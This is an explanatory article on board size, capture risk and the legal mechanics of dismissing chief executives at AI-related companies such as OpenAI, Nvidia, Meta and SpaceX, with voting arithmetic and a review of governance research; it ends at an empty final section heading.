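# Board size, board capture and the removal of chief executives at AI companies

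## What a board does, and the case against small ones

A board of directors is the group with legal authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive when it loses confidence in them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both have small boards that include insiders, meaning executives, founders or employees of the company.

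Critics of this arrangement worry that a handful of people have power over a technology that affects everybody, and that anyone who wants to influence the company has only those few people to win over. This could lead to board capture, in which directors who should supervise management come to serve it, or another interested party, because of money, personal ties, dependence or the way they got their seats. Capture doesn't have to involve a crime. A director who owes the seat to the chief executive, and likes having it, may let things pass that an outsider would question, even if nobody has offered anything. However, a fair amount of research suggests that small boards supervise better than large ones, so it isn't obvious that more directors would help.

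### Boards, charters and bylaws

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the board the job of managing the business or directing those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Most directors of large companies do this part-time, meeting several times a year and leaving daily management to the officers, especially the chief executive. Under the Code's *§ 142. Officers* (2023), a company's bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' titles and duties, and so create the chief executive's job.

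A company's governing rules are in two documents, the charter and the bylaws. The charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) is the founding document, which the company files with the state. It sets out the company's purpose and classes of shares, and changing it normally takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the board. The bylaws rank below the charter and set the working rules, such as how many directors there are, how they call a meeting and what majority a decision needs. Bylaws are easier to change, which matters because someone who can rewrite them can often add seats to the board and fill those seats with allies.

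Directors can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote at a properly called meeting, unless the charter or bylaws require more. They don't need permission from a court or the shareholders. An employment contract may entitle the chief executive to a large payment, but it doesn't usually entitle them to keep the job. Many chief executives are also directors, and they keep their board seats after being dismissed, because in an ordinary Delaware company the power to remove directors belongs to the shareholders.

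Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year and with one vote per share. So the directors, who can fire the chief executive, answer to the shareholders, at least on paper.

### Boards without shareholders

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and in many nonprofits the directors themselves choose new directors. OpenAI started this way. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Elon Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit whose three founding directors (Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever) would elect two outsiders by majority vote. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an earlier proposal from June 2015, in which Altman suggested a governance group of five and thought that whoever ended up running the research team probably shouldn't be on it.

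A self-electing board is well protected from investors. After 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit arm that took in billions of dollars, mostly from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had six seats and that nobody on it was allowed a financial interest in the company. Some people saw this as a strength. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* recalled that a week before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, invited a Paris audience to prefer technology from a nonprofit over that from a company controlled by one person, a dig at Meta.

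The protection has a drawback, though. If the first few directors are friends of the chief executive, there is no yearly election to replace them. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they don't vote on who sits on the board. The directors may also be able to remove each other. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) admits that in November 2017 the other founders privately considered removing Musk from the nonprofit's board, though they decided against it.

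OpenAI's business and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, under the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024). Directors of a conventional company may consider other groups only so far as doing so also serves the shareholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains. Delaware created the PBC in 2013 and made converting to one easier in 2020.

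A 2026 case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, illustrates the difference. When an ordinary company sells control of itself, the long-standing *Revlon* rule requires directors to get the best price they reasonably can. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the rule does not bind PBC directors, because seeking only the highest price is incompatible with their duty to balance competing interests. Few other rulings exist, as Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes.

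The PBC form changes the reasons a board can give for keeping or dismissing a chief executive. Directors could dismiss a profitable chief executive for neglecting the public purpose, or keep an unprofitable one for serving it, and defend either choice as balancing. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the charter provides otherwise, and only those with a sizeable stake can sue over a failure to balance. PBC directors therefore have more discretion than usual, so it matters more who they are.

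### The argument in three premises

The case against small boards at AI companies comes down to three claims:

1. A few people hold the deciding votes.
2. Some of those people depend on the chief executive.
3. The gain from winning them over grows with the company's value.

Put together, they predict a board that gets easier to capture as the company succeeds. Each could be wrong, and for different reasons.

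The claim about deciding votes rests partly on the number of directors, which can mislead. The claim would fail if shareholders or some other body could quickly replace the directors, or if employees and investors could in practice force them to reverse a decision, since people outside the board would then hold the real power. It would also be much weaker if large boards leave the hard decisions to two or three influential members anyway.

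Dependence on the chief executive is harder to observe. Evidence against it would be that someone else selected the directors, that they draw no important income from the company and that they have voted against management on important decisions. The 2023 dismissal of Altman counts against this premise. Four of the six directors voted him out and only three of the six were non-employees, so at least one executive must have voted to dismiss him. Executives depend on the chief executive for their jobs, but they also know things that outside directors don't.

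Suppose that keeping a friendly chief executive in place is worth a thousandth of the company's value to some investor or supplier. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* gave OpenAI's reported value in November 2023 as $80 billion, and AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put it at $852 billion in May 2026. The investor or supplier's gain would rise from $80 million to $852 million, while the number of directors to win over would stay about the same. This argument for capture is weaker if money can't easily influence the directors, which was the point of OpenAI's old ban on financial interests. Scrutiny from journalists, regulators and courts also rises with a company's value, and may make capture harder as fast as the potential gain grows. And a bad chief executive does more damage at a bigger company, so shareholders gain more from a board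 that does its job.

A reader could accept that a few people hold the votes and reject the rest of the argument. The worry would then be that nobody can overrule them, whether or not anyone has captured them.

### Early versions of the argument

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, posted on X that most companies of OpenAI's "size and consequence" have 8 to 15 directors, all with more board experience and most of them independent (that is, without a job, business tie or other interest that would bias them towards management). The BBC quoted the post while explaining how four votes could be enough to remove him. Mayer's complaint was that the board was too small and inexperienced to be trusted with the decision. That concerns competence and legitimacy, though people sometimes cite her post as a warning about capture. Her argument also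 rests on what other companies do, and they could be wrong.

The founders of OpenAI had argued about the same subject six years earlier. Their emails came out because Musk sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024 over the shift to a structure with a for-profit arm. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, among other things. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that he lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge agreed.

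In the summer of 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Its founders wanted a company that could raise money for computing power, but they could not agree on who would control it. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include notes that Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, sent to Musk on 28 August. Brockman and Sutskever wondered whether Musk needed absolute control, and whether a broader board might overrule him if everyone else disagreed. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. Musk found this "very annoying" and suggested that they start their own company.

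Musk made his own proposal on 13 September, in an email that OpenAI published. His class of investors would appoint four directors and ordinary shareholders would appoint three, in effect Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk would have "initial control", but the board would grow to 12 members, or more like 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Of anything in the emails, this comes closest to the modern argument against small boards, because it ties the number of directors to what is at stake. With 16 directors, Musk's four seats would be a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

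Adding or removing a particular director would have needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors would therefore have been a blocking group, meaning the smallest group whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. With seven directors, Musk's side would have had four votes, enough for an ordinary majority and twice what it needed to keep out any newcomer. The growth that was supposed to dilute Musk's control therefore depended on the consent of his own appointees. At 16 directors his side would have lost its majority, but its four directors could still have blocked every new name, as could the founders' three, and any two directors could have protected a third from removal.

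Musk didn't expect any of this to matter. He wrote that, in his experience, boards of good and smart people are reasonable and a single vote is basically never pivotal.

Sutskever and Brockman rejected the terms a week later. They told Musk they were willing to be "easily firable", but that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had apparently argued that the others' freedom to leave was protection enough. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual who left. In the same email, they admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns two or three years away drive their decisions, and that they hadn't pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. This bears on the premise about money, because their stake made control seem less urgent for a while even though nobody had bribed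 them.

OpenAI chose which emails to post while Musk was suing it, so the selection is partisan, though the words are Musk's own. Trial testimony supported part of the story. According to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026), Musk testified that he at first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, and that both would shrink as the company took on shareholders. OpenAI replied that he gave no assurance of that. *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk wouldn't sign a contract to give up control later, and that when his co-founders asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk mused about passing it to his children.

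By the end of the trial, people other than the founders were making the same complaint. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told AP that the trial was a reminder of how much AI's course depends on "a remarkably small group" of powerful people in technology and their feuds.

### Why removal matters more at an AI company

At most companies a bad chief executive mainly costs the shareholders money, and someone outside can usually step in, as when a regulator makes a carmaker recall its cars. Frontier AI developers face fewer outside checks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still helps. The paper objects that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but no AI laboratory has yet described anyone outside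 the company who can stop anything. It also stresses that some decisions can't be undone; a developer can't recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. It proposes that a safety concern should go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body with the power to halt training or release. That body doesn't exist yet, so for now the board is the last step, and a board that can't dismiss the chief executive has little to back up a refusal. The paper reasons from older institutions such as bank supervision and has no data on how laboratories make decisions, and three of its four authors work on tools for the sort of decision review they recommend. Dismissal is also an imprecise way to stop a product release. But the paper's test for any such power is whether someone has used it or tried it out under observation, and that is a fair test to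 apply to boards. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he was back in the job a few days later.

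## Who can remove a chief executive: votes, seats and share classes

The power to remove a chief executive depends partly on whether a majority of directors will vote for it and partly on who can replace those directors. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman in 2023 because OpenAI's board had six members. On a board of eight, the same four directors would have been one vote short of a majority. At a company where Altman held most of the shareholders' votes, they could have dismissed him, but he could then have voted them out.

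### How a dismissal works

Before a board can vote to remove a chief executive, someone has to call a meeting. Section 141 of the Delaware Code, which covers boards, has no rule on who may do that or how much notice the other directors get, so a company's bylaws usually settle both. These bylaws matter most when the chief executive also chairs the board, as at Meta and SpaceX, because the other directors then need a way to meet without the chair's help. Directors on a conference call count as present as long as all the participants can hear each other.

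A board meeting can only take decisions if it has a quorum, meaning a minimum attendance. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones, and bylaws can lower it to no less than a third. In one Delaware case, a company with three board seats had only one remaining director, Farley, who issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. He had no authority to do either, because one director out of three did not meet the company's quorum.

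Once there is a quorum, the default rule requires a majority of the directors present, not of the whole board. In theory, a board of 11 could dismiss its chief executive with four votes if only six directors attended, or with three votes if only four attended, the lowest quorum the law allows. But a chief executive's allies will normally attend if they know what the meeting is for, so full attendance is a more realistic assumption. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the person abstaining is still present.

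Directors can also act without a meeting, by written consent, but only if all of them agree. A chief executive who sits on the board can refuse to sign, so a contested dismissal has to happen at a meeting. The Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) lets shareholders with just enough votes to win at a meeting act by signing a consent instead, without prior notice, unless the charter forbids it. A single holder with most of the votes may therefore be able to remove directors before they know about it.

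A board can delegate most of its powers to a committee. The statute bars committees from changing the bylaws, among other things, but not from dismissing an officer. So a board of 11 could hand the decision to three independent directors, and two of them could then dismiss the chief executive. The full board has to vote to set up the committee, so this doesn't solve the problem of a divided board, but it lets a willing majority keep the chief executive's allies out of the discussion.

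### Losing the job and losing the seat

Dismissing a chief executive does not remove them from the board, which is up to the shareholders. Under section 141(k) of the Code, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause (whether or not the director has done something wrong). If the company has a staggered board, on which only some of the seats come up for election each year, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elected a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

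This last exception affects most start-ups. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a start-up's board usually consists of its founders, representatives of its largest investors and eventually one or two independent directors. If the investors elect their directors through their own class of shares, a founder who owns most of the ordinary shares can't remove those directors. Anthropic uses the same kind of right to let a trust with no financial stake elect a majority of its board.

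A dismissed chief executive who keeps a board seat can vote on the choice of successor, see the board's papers and argue for reinstatement. Shareholders could remove them from the board, but that may take months at a company with thousands of shareholders. If a company goes 13 months without an annual meeting to elect directors, the Delaware Code lets any shareholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to order one.

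### Counting the votes

Suppose a board has n directors, of whom i are insiders who will back the chief executive whatever happens. The chief executive is usually one of them. Everybody attends, and dismissal takes a majority of the full board. The share of the other directors who have to vote for dismissal is then:

(⌊n/2⌋ + 1) / (n − i)

Here ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. The numerator is the size of the minimal winning coalition, the smallest group that can take the decision if its members agree. The denominator is the number of people who could join. On a board of seven with two loyal insiders, the coalition needs four votes from only five possible members.

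To survive, a chief executive needs only a blocking group, and the insiders already make up part of it. On that board of seven, four votes against (or abstentions) stop a dismissal, so a chief executive with two loyal insiders has to win over just two of the other five directors. Under a two-thirds rule, like OpenAI's current one, the numerator becomes two-thirds of n, rounded up. The table gives both for boards with two loyal insiders.

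| Directors | Majority rule: others needed to dismiss | Majority rule: others needed to block | Two-thirds rule: others needed to dismiss | Two-thirds rule: others needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 | impossible (4 votes needed, 3 available) | 0 |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 of 7 | 3 | 6 of 7 | 2 |
| 11 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 8 of 9 | 2 |

In this table, small boards are better for the chief executive under a majority rule. A chief executive with two loyal insiders needs one more ally on a board of five and four more on a board of 11. A two-thirds rule removes much of the advantage of a small board. Under that rule, the same chief executive needs only two more allies on a board of 11, as many as on a board of seven under a majority rule.

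But larger boards make dismissal easier in the table mostly because the number of insiders stays at two. If the number of insiders grows in proportion to the board, the advantage disappears. A board of 14 with four loyal insiders needs eight of the other ten directors to dismiss the chief executive, which is 80%, the same share as four of five on a board of seven with two insiders. The chief executive would, however, have to win over three directors instead of two to block the dismissal.

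If two insiders always vote against dismissal and each of the other directors independently has a 70% chance of voting for it, a majority vote to dismiss succeeds about 34% of the time on a board of five, 53% on a board of seven, 65% on nine and 73% on 11. Under a two-thirds rule, the figures are 0%, 17%, 33% and 20%. The last figure falls because two-thirds of 11 rounds up to eight votes, which must all come from the nine other directors. Real directors talk to each other and hear the same evidence, often from the chief executive, so their votes aren't independent and board size has a smaller effect than in this example. Insiders also aren't always loyal, as at least one executive voted against Altman in 2023.

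### Vacancies, new seats and recusals

Small changes to a board can matter more than its official size. In the earlier example of a seven-member board with two loyal insiders, a dismissal needs the votes of four of the other five directors when everybody attends.

On a board of seven with two insiders and five other directors, removing the chief executive takes four votes. If one of the five resigns, a majority of the remaining six is still four, so the other four must be unanimous and any one of them can block the removal. If an insider resigns instead, removal still takes four of the five, so the chief executive loses a supporting vote without becoming easier to remove.

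If two of the five outside directors on a seven-seat board resign, the two insiders can block a vote to remove the chief executive by staying away. The three remaining outside directors are a majority of the five directors left, but they can't hold a valid meeting alone. Under the default rule a quorum is still four, because the board still has seven seats. Bylaws that set a lower quorum would solve this, as would filling the empty seats, provided that someone other than the chief executive's allies chooses the new directors.

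Adding a seat to a board with an odd number of members also raises the number of votes needed to dismiss the chief executive. When a seven-member board adds an eighth director, the number rises from four to five. If the chief executive already has one friend on the board and the new director is independent, dismissal takes five of the six remaining directors, and the chief executive still needs two of them to survive. If the new director is also a friend, dismissal takes all five of the remaining directors. The bylaws normally govern the number of directors, so a chief executive with a friendly majority can add a seat to make that majority safer before anyone has a complaint.

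Recusal, where a director steps aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, can change the number of votes needed. Nothing in section 141 requires a chief executive to leave while the board votes on their dismissal. If both insiders did leave, five directors would be present and three votes would be enough. If the insiders stayed and one outsider stepped aside, for example because they had invested in a company that does business with this one, six would be present and all four remaining outsiders would have to agree. Even a fair objection to one outsider's conflict of interest can therefore keep a chief executive in office.

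How hard it is to remove a chief executive depends on the exact wording of the voting rule. A majority of directors present is easier to reach when some directors stay away, whereas under a rule requiring a majority of directors in office, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the rule counts all seats, filled or not, each vacancy makes removal harder. For example, if our board of seven needed two-thirds of all seats, dismissal would take five votes, and the resignation of one outsider would make it impossible until somebody filled the seat.

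### Directors with more than one vote

So far each director has had one vote, but Delaware law doesn't require this. Section 141(d) allows a charter to give one or more directors more or less voting power than the others. An early version of the provision, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 437*, allowed this only for directors elected by a particular class of shares, but the current text covers any director. If a charter does this, every reference in the statute to a majority of the directors means a majority of their votes.

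Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Press reports in 2025 said that her vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows this, but only if the weighted vote is in the company's charter, so the charter would show whether the reports are correct.

If a chief executive on a board of five has one vote more than the other four directors combined, the chief executive holds five of the nine votes. The chief executive is then both a minimal winning coalition and a blocking group, and can pass any ordinary resolution alone. The other directors can advise, object or resign, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive. A much smaller weighting can also make dismissal difficult. If the chief executive has three votes on our board of seven, the total is nine, so a dismissal needs five votes,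 which is all five of the directors who aren't insiders.

Founders can get some of the same protection in less visible ways. *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman's Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster*, by the law firm DarrowEverett, recommends several to clients, including a right for founders to veto their own removal and an employment contract that allows dismissal only for cause. It also points out that a large severance payment can deter a board from dismissing a founder. But a contract mostly makes dismissal more expensive, whereas a veto written into the charter can stop it.

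### Nvidia: six of eleven

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, and its rule for removing a chief executive is close to the standard one. According to Mint, its bylaws allow a majority of the directors in office to remove any officer, with or without cause. Nvidia has 11 directors, so six votes would remove its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang. The bylaws do not exempt founders or require a shareholder vote. If Huang voted against his own removal, six of the other ten directors would have to vote for it.

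Nvidia's chief executive is harder to remove from the board than from his job. Shareholders can remove a director for cause with a majority of the votes, but they need 66.66% to do so without cause, which is more than the simple majority in section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law. They also cannot quickly elect somebody else. Under Nvidia's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024), a shareholder who wants to nominate a director at the annual meeting must normally give notice between 90 and 120 days before the anniversary of the previous annual meeting.

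The same bylaws include a small safeguard against capture, which requires nominees to declare in writing that they have no undisclosed agreement with anyone about how they would vote as a director. This wouldn't catch a director who was merely grateful for the job, but it makes a secret promise about votes a breach of the company's rules.

The argument that a few people hold the deciding votes is most accurate at a company like this. Nobody outside the board has a say in whether Huang keeps his job, at least in the short term, so the number of directors determines how many people someone would have to persuade to remove him.

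### Meta: a founder who can replace the board

Going by the board alone, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, looks easier to remove than most. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists 12 nominees for director and classes 11 of them as independent. If the usual majority rule applies, seven of the other 11 directors could dismiss him, and he would need the support of five of them to prevent that.

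Meta has two share classes, meaning categories of stock with their own voting and economic rights. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. In April 2026, directors and executives as a group held 341.8 million Class B shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's. Meta (2026) reported that the shares present at its May meeting carried about 5.18 billion votes, or 92.19% of the total. That puts the total at about 5.62 billion votes, of which the group has roughly 61%. PRI, a network of responsible investors, gives a similar figure of more than 61% for Zuckerberg in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, its page on a shareholder proposal.

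Meta elects all its directors every year. If the board dismissed Zuckerberg, he could elect a new board by the next annual meeting at the latest, and the new directors could reinstate him. The 11 independent directors know this, and it very likely affects them. Meta warns buyers of Class A shares about "limitations" on their ability to influence corporate matters, in a passage quoted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors.

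The gap between Zuckerberg's voting power and his financial stake has also widened. DarrowEverett notes that when Facebook went public in 2012, he had 57% of the votes and 28% of the economic interest. The 2026 figures imply that he now owns a little over 13% of the shares, even though his share of the votes has risen. This is partly because other early holders sold their shares. High-vote stock usually converts to ordinary stock when sold, so holders who keep theirs gain a larger share of the votes without buying anything.

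### SpaceX: removal by one share class

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it took over xAI, the company behind the Grok models. It is incorporated in Texas, so the Delaware sections don't apply, but the main difference is in its charter. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, removing Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director requires a majority of the Class B votes. Musk has about 91.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

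His share of all the votes is slightly lower. The filing put it at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed that they did. Fortune (2026), reporting on an earlier version of the filing, put his control at 79% and his equity at 42%.

Some of these votes come from shares that he hasn't earned yet. In early 2026 the board granted him about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares. He keeps a billion of them only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on data centres beyond Earth. But he can already vote all of them, and they carry about a fifth of the company's votes. He would still have a majority without them, but they would let him sell other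 shares with less risk of losing control.

SpaceX's board had eight members when the company went public. Class B holders elect 51% of the seats, rounded up, which makes five, and Musk's overall voting majority lets him choose the other three as well. The board judged five of the eight directors, a majority, to be independent. Under Nvidia's rule, those five could dismiss Musk if they all agreed, but under SpaceX's charter even their unanimous vote could not remove him as chief executive without his consent.

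The clause goes further than Meta's arrangement. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard Law School professor who studies corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that it "is not common". He said that removal is usually left to the board, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the directors.

Zuckerberg and Musk would both keep their jobs in the end, but I think the difference matters in practice because a founder in Zuckerberg's position would have to act publicly to get the job back.

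If a board can dismiss a chief executive who controls the shareholder vote, it can appoint a successor who would have legal authority over the company for some days or months. Regulators, employees and other shareholders would hear the board's reasons before the dismissed chief executive could overrule it. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk without the votes attached to his own shares, even if they believe he is too ill to run the company.

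Musk's co-founders at OpenAI had asked what would happen to his control when he died. At SpaceX, his heirs could inherit his extra votes. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, but transfers to family members and certain trusts are exempt.

### The case for founder control, and its cost

Defenders of these structures argue that shareholders can be impatient. A company that spends heavily on a project that may take ten years to pay off will have bad quarters, and investors who want a quick return may push the board to drop the project or the person behind it. In 2026, Meta's board opposed a proposal to give every share one vote, arguing that the current structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. A founder with a large stake also has a strong reason to care how the company does.

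At an AI company, a founder-CEO with a majority of the votes could delay a profitable model that failed a safety test, even if investors wanted to appoint someone less cautious. This advantage depends on the founder being cautious. The same votes would protect a founder who released the model over the objections of every other director.

SpaceX's filing plainly warned investors that Musk would control the election of directors, and they still bought about $85.7 billion of its shares. That suggests buyers thought the shares were worth the price, but it isn't evidence about people who own no shares and might be affected by what the company builds.

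When a founder has voting control, nobody else can correct the founder's mistakes. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to SpaceX's plans in a June 2026 letter. The Council treats "one share, one vote" as a bedrock principle because a single class of stock keeps the board accountable to all shareholders (CII, 2026). The problem gets worse as the founder's equity stake shrinks. If Zuckerberg makes a decision that costs Meta's shareholders $100 billion, he bears a little over $13 billion of the loss, and the shareholders who bear the rest can't outvote him.

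Suing is not much of a substitute for voting power at SpaceX. Its bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of the shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. They need a similar stake to put a proposal to a vote.

Founder control also means that someone who wants to capture Meta or SpaceX needs to win over only the founder, who has the last word, rather than a majority of the directors. The founder is extremely rich and so probably hard to bribe, but he may have other companies, political interests or personal loyalties that could sway him. Adding independent directors to either board would improve the advice he gets and might embarrass him into listening, but it wouldn't give anyone else the power to remove him.

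One compromise is to give founders extra votes for a limited time. The shareholder proposal that PRI published asked Meta to phase out its unequal voting rights within seven years, or on some other timetable that the board could justify. Zuckerberg has most of the votes, so the proposal can't pass unless he supports it.

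## Whether small boards supervise better or worse than large ones

Two influential articles from the early 1990s argued that chief executives find large boards easier to control than small ones. The opposite might seem likely at a company whose directors can dismiss the chief executive, as Nvidia's can, because a chief executive facing a larger board would have to win over more people to survive a vote.

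Several large American companies declined for years while their directors did very little. The economist Michael Jensen estimated that General Motors would have been about $100 billion better off by the end of the 1980s if it had put the money it spent on research and equipment into an equally risky investment. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993), he blamed boards for acting too late and argued that they work less well once they have more than seven or eight members. In *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance* (1992), Lipton, a corporate lawyer, and Lorsch, a Harvard Business School professor, came to a similar view from experience. Jensen cited them as recommending seven or eight directors, but their article allows up to ten and prefers eight or nine.

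### How size could weaken a board

The first problem is that directors on a larger board each have less time to speak. In 1992 a typical board met fewer than eight times a year, rarely for a full working day, and management's reports took up much of each meeting. If two hours remain for open discussion, each director has 15 minutes on a board of eight and seven and a half on a board of 16. Lipton and Lorsch thought that on boards of more than ten, it becomes hard for everyone to give an opinion, and directors come to feel that they aren't supposed to give one.

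Directors then stay silent out of politeness, which Jensen complained that boards put ahead of frankness. He repeated a story about John Hanley, the retired head of the chemicals company Monsanto, who agreed to join a board if he could first meet the company's lawyer and accountants. At the first board dinner the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed unsure whether he was there to be a director or the chief executive. Hanley left the board after a year.

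Directors who hardly talk to each other can't find out that they share the same doubts. This suits the chief executive, who knows the company best, usually sets the agenda and decides which papers the directors see. Lipton and Lorsch stressed that chief executives don't usually plan to dominate the board. They do so because they have the most time and information.

Larger boards also encourage free-riding, which means leaving a shared job to others. Checking up on a chief executive takes a director's time and goodwill, while the whole company benefits. One director's vote is also less likely to be decisive as the board grows. If every other director independently has a 60% chance of voting for dismissal, a single vote is decisive about 35% of the time on a board of five and 20% of the time on a board of 11. A director on the larger board therefore has less reason to study the accounts and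 more reason to assume that somebody else has.

Directors may also fear being on the losing side of a vote. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) mathematically models a board in which each director owns some shares and has a private, imperfect impression of the chief executive's ability. If the chief executive survives a vote, the directors who voted for dismissal are penalised, for example by losing their nomination for the next election. A director who thinks the chief executive is bad may therefore vote to keep them because too few colleagues seem likely to vote for dismissal. The board can end up keeping a chief executive whom most of its members privately want to replace. The result holds even if directors can talk beforehand, provided that talking is a significant burden.

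Directors who fear voting for dismissal and losing have more reason to worry on a larger board, unless their colleagues are fairly likely to dissent too. Suppose a director votes for dismissal and thinks each colleague has a 40% chance of doing the same. The motion fails 48% of the time on a board of five and 63% of the time on a board of 11. If each colleague has a 50% chance, the figures are 31% and 38%. At 60%, they are nearly equal, at 18% and 17%.

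Directors who force out a chief executive may harm their own careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reported on research from the universities of St Gallen and Zurich into S&P 1500 companies. Directors who took part in forcing out a chief executive were more likely to stop serving on any board. Those who remained directors typically lost board seats within five years, mostly at the company that fired the chief executive, and their new seats tended to be at smaller, less prestigious companies. Companies that fire their chief executives are often in trouble, which may explain some of these effects. But a director who expects this kind of harm has a reason to let others act first.

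The smallest possible board is not necessarily the best. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, each extra director brings another independent impression of the chief executive, so the members of a larger board know more collectively, though they find it harder to act. The best size depends on how accurate those impressions are and how the penalty for failed dissent compares with the directors' losses as shareholders under a bad chief executive. Bad public news makes directors in the model more willing to vote on their private doubts, but good public news can make them less willing, because each expects the others to support the chief executive. A run of good results could therefore protect a chief executive whom the directors have good private reasons to remove.

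### When adding directors helps

Apart from these effects, board size alone can change the odds of a majority. Suppose that a dismissal is justified, that no director is certain to back the chief executive, and that each director independently has a 60% chance of favouring dismissal. A majority forms 68% of the time on a board of five and 75% of the time on a board of 11. If each director has only a 40% chance, the figures are 32% and 25%. At exactly 50%, a board with any odd number of directors has an even chance. This is known as Condorcet's jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French thinker who worked it out for juries.

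A larger board is more likely to do whatever its typical director is inclined to do. Extra directors therefore help on a board that leans towards acting and do harm on one that leans towards leaving the chief executive alone. The lean matters much more than the number of directors. Going from five directors to 11 on a board that leans towards acting raises the chance of a justified dismissal by seven percentage points. Replacing five directors who each have a 40% chance of voting for a justified dismissal with five who each have a 60% chance raises it by 36 points.

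A little free-riding can also cancel the gain from size. If it lowers each director's chance of favouring the dismissal from 60% to 57% on the board of 11, a majority forms 68% of the time, the same as on the board of five.

Real directors also listen to each other. Suppose they speak in turn, and each says what they privately think unless one side is already ahead by two, in which case they agree with that side. The table shows how often the board then dismisses a chief executive who deserves it.

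| Each director's chance of privately favouring dismissal | How directors vote | Board of 5 | Board of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Independently | 68% | 75% |
| 60% | In turn, following a lead of two | 67% | 69% |
| 40% | Independently | 32% | 25% |
| 40% | In turn, following a lead of two | 33% | 31% |

When directors follow earlier speakers, board size loses most of its effect, because the first few speakers usually settle the matter and the rest add only votes. If everybody copies the most respected director, the board is right as often as that one person is, whether it has five members or 50. The order of speaking can matter more than the number of speakers. If the other directors follow the first two speakers, and both are allies of the chief executive, the dismissal always fails, even if every other director privately favours it. This is one reason it matters that the chief executive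 so often runs the meeting. Lipton and Lorsch wanted each board to pick a leader from its independent directors, whom the chief executive would consult about agendas and who could act quickly in a crisis.

### What the studies found

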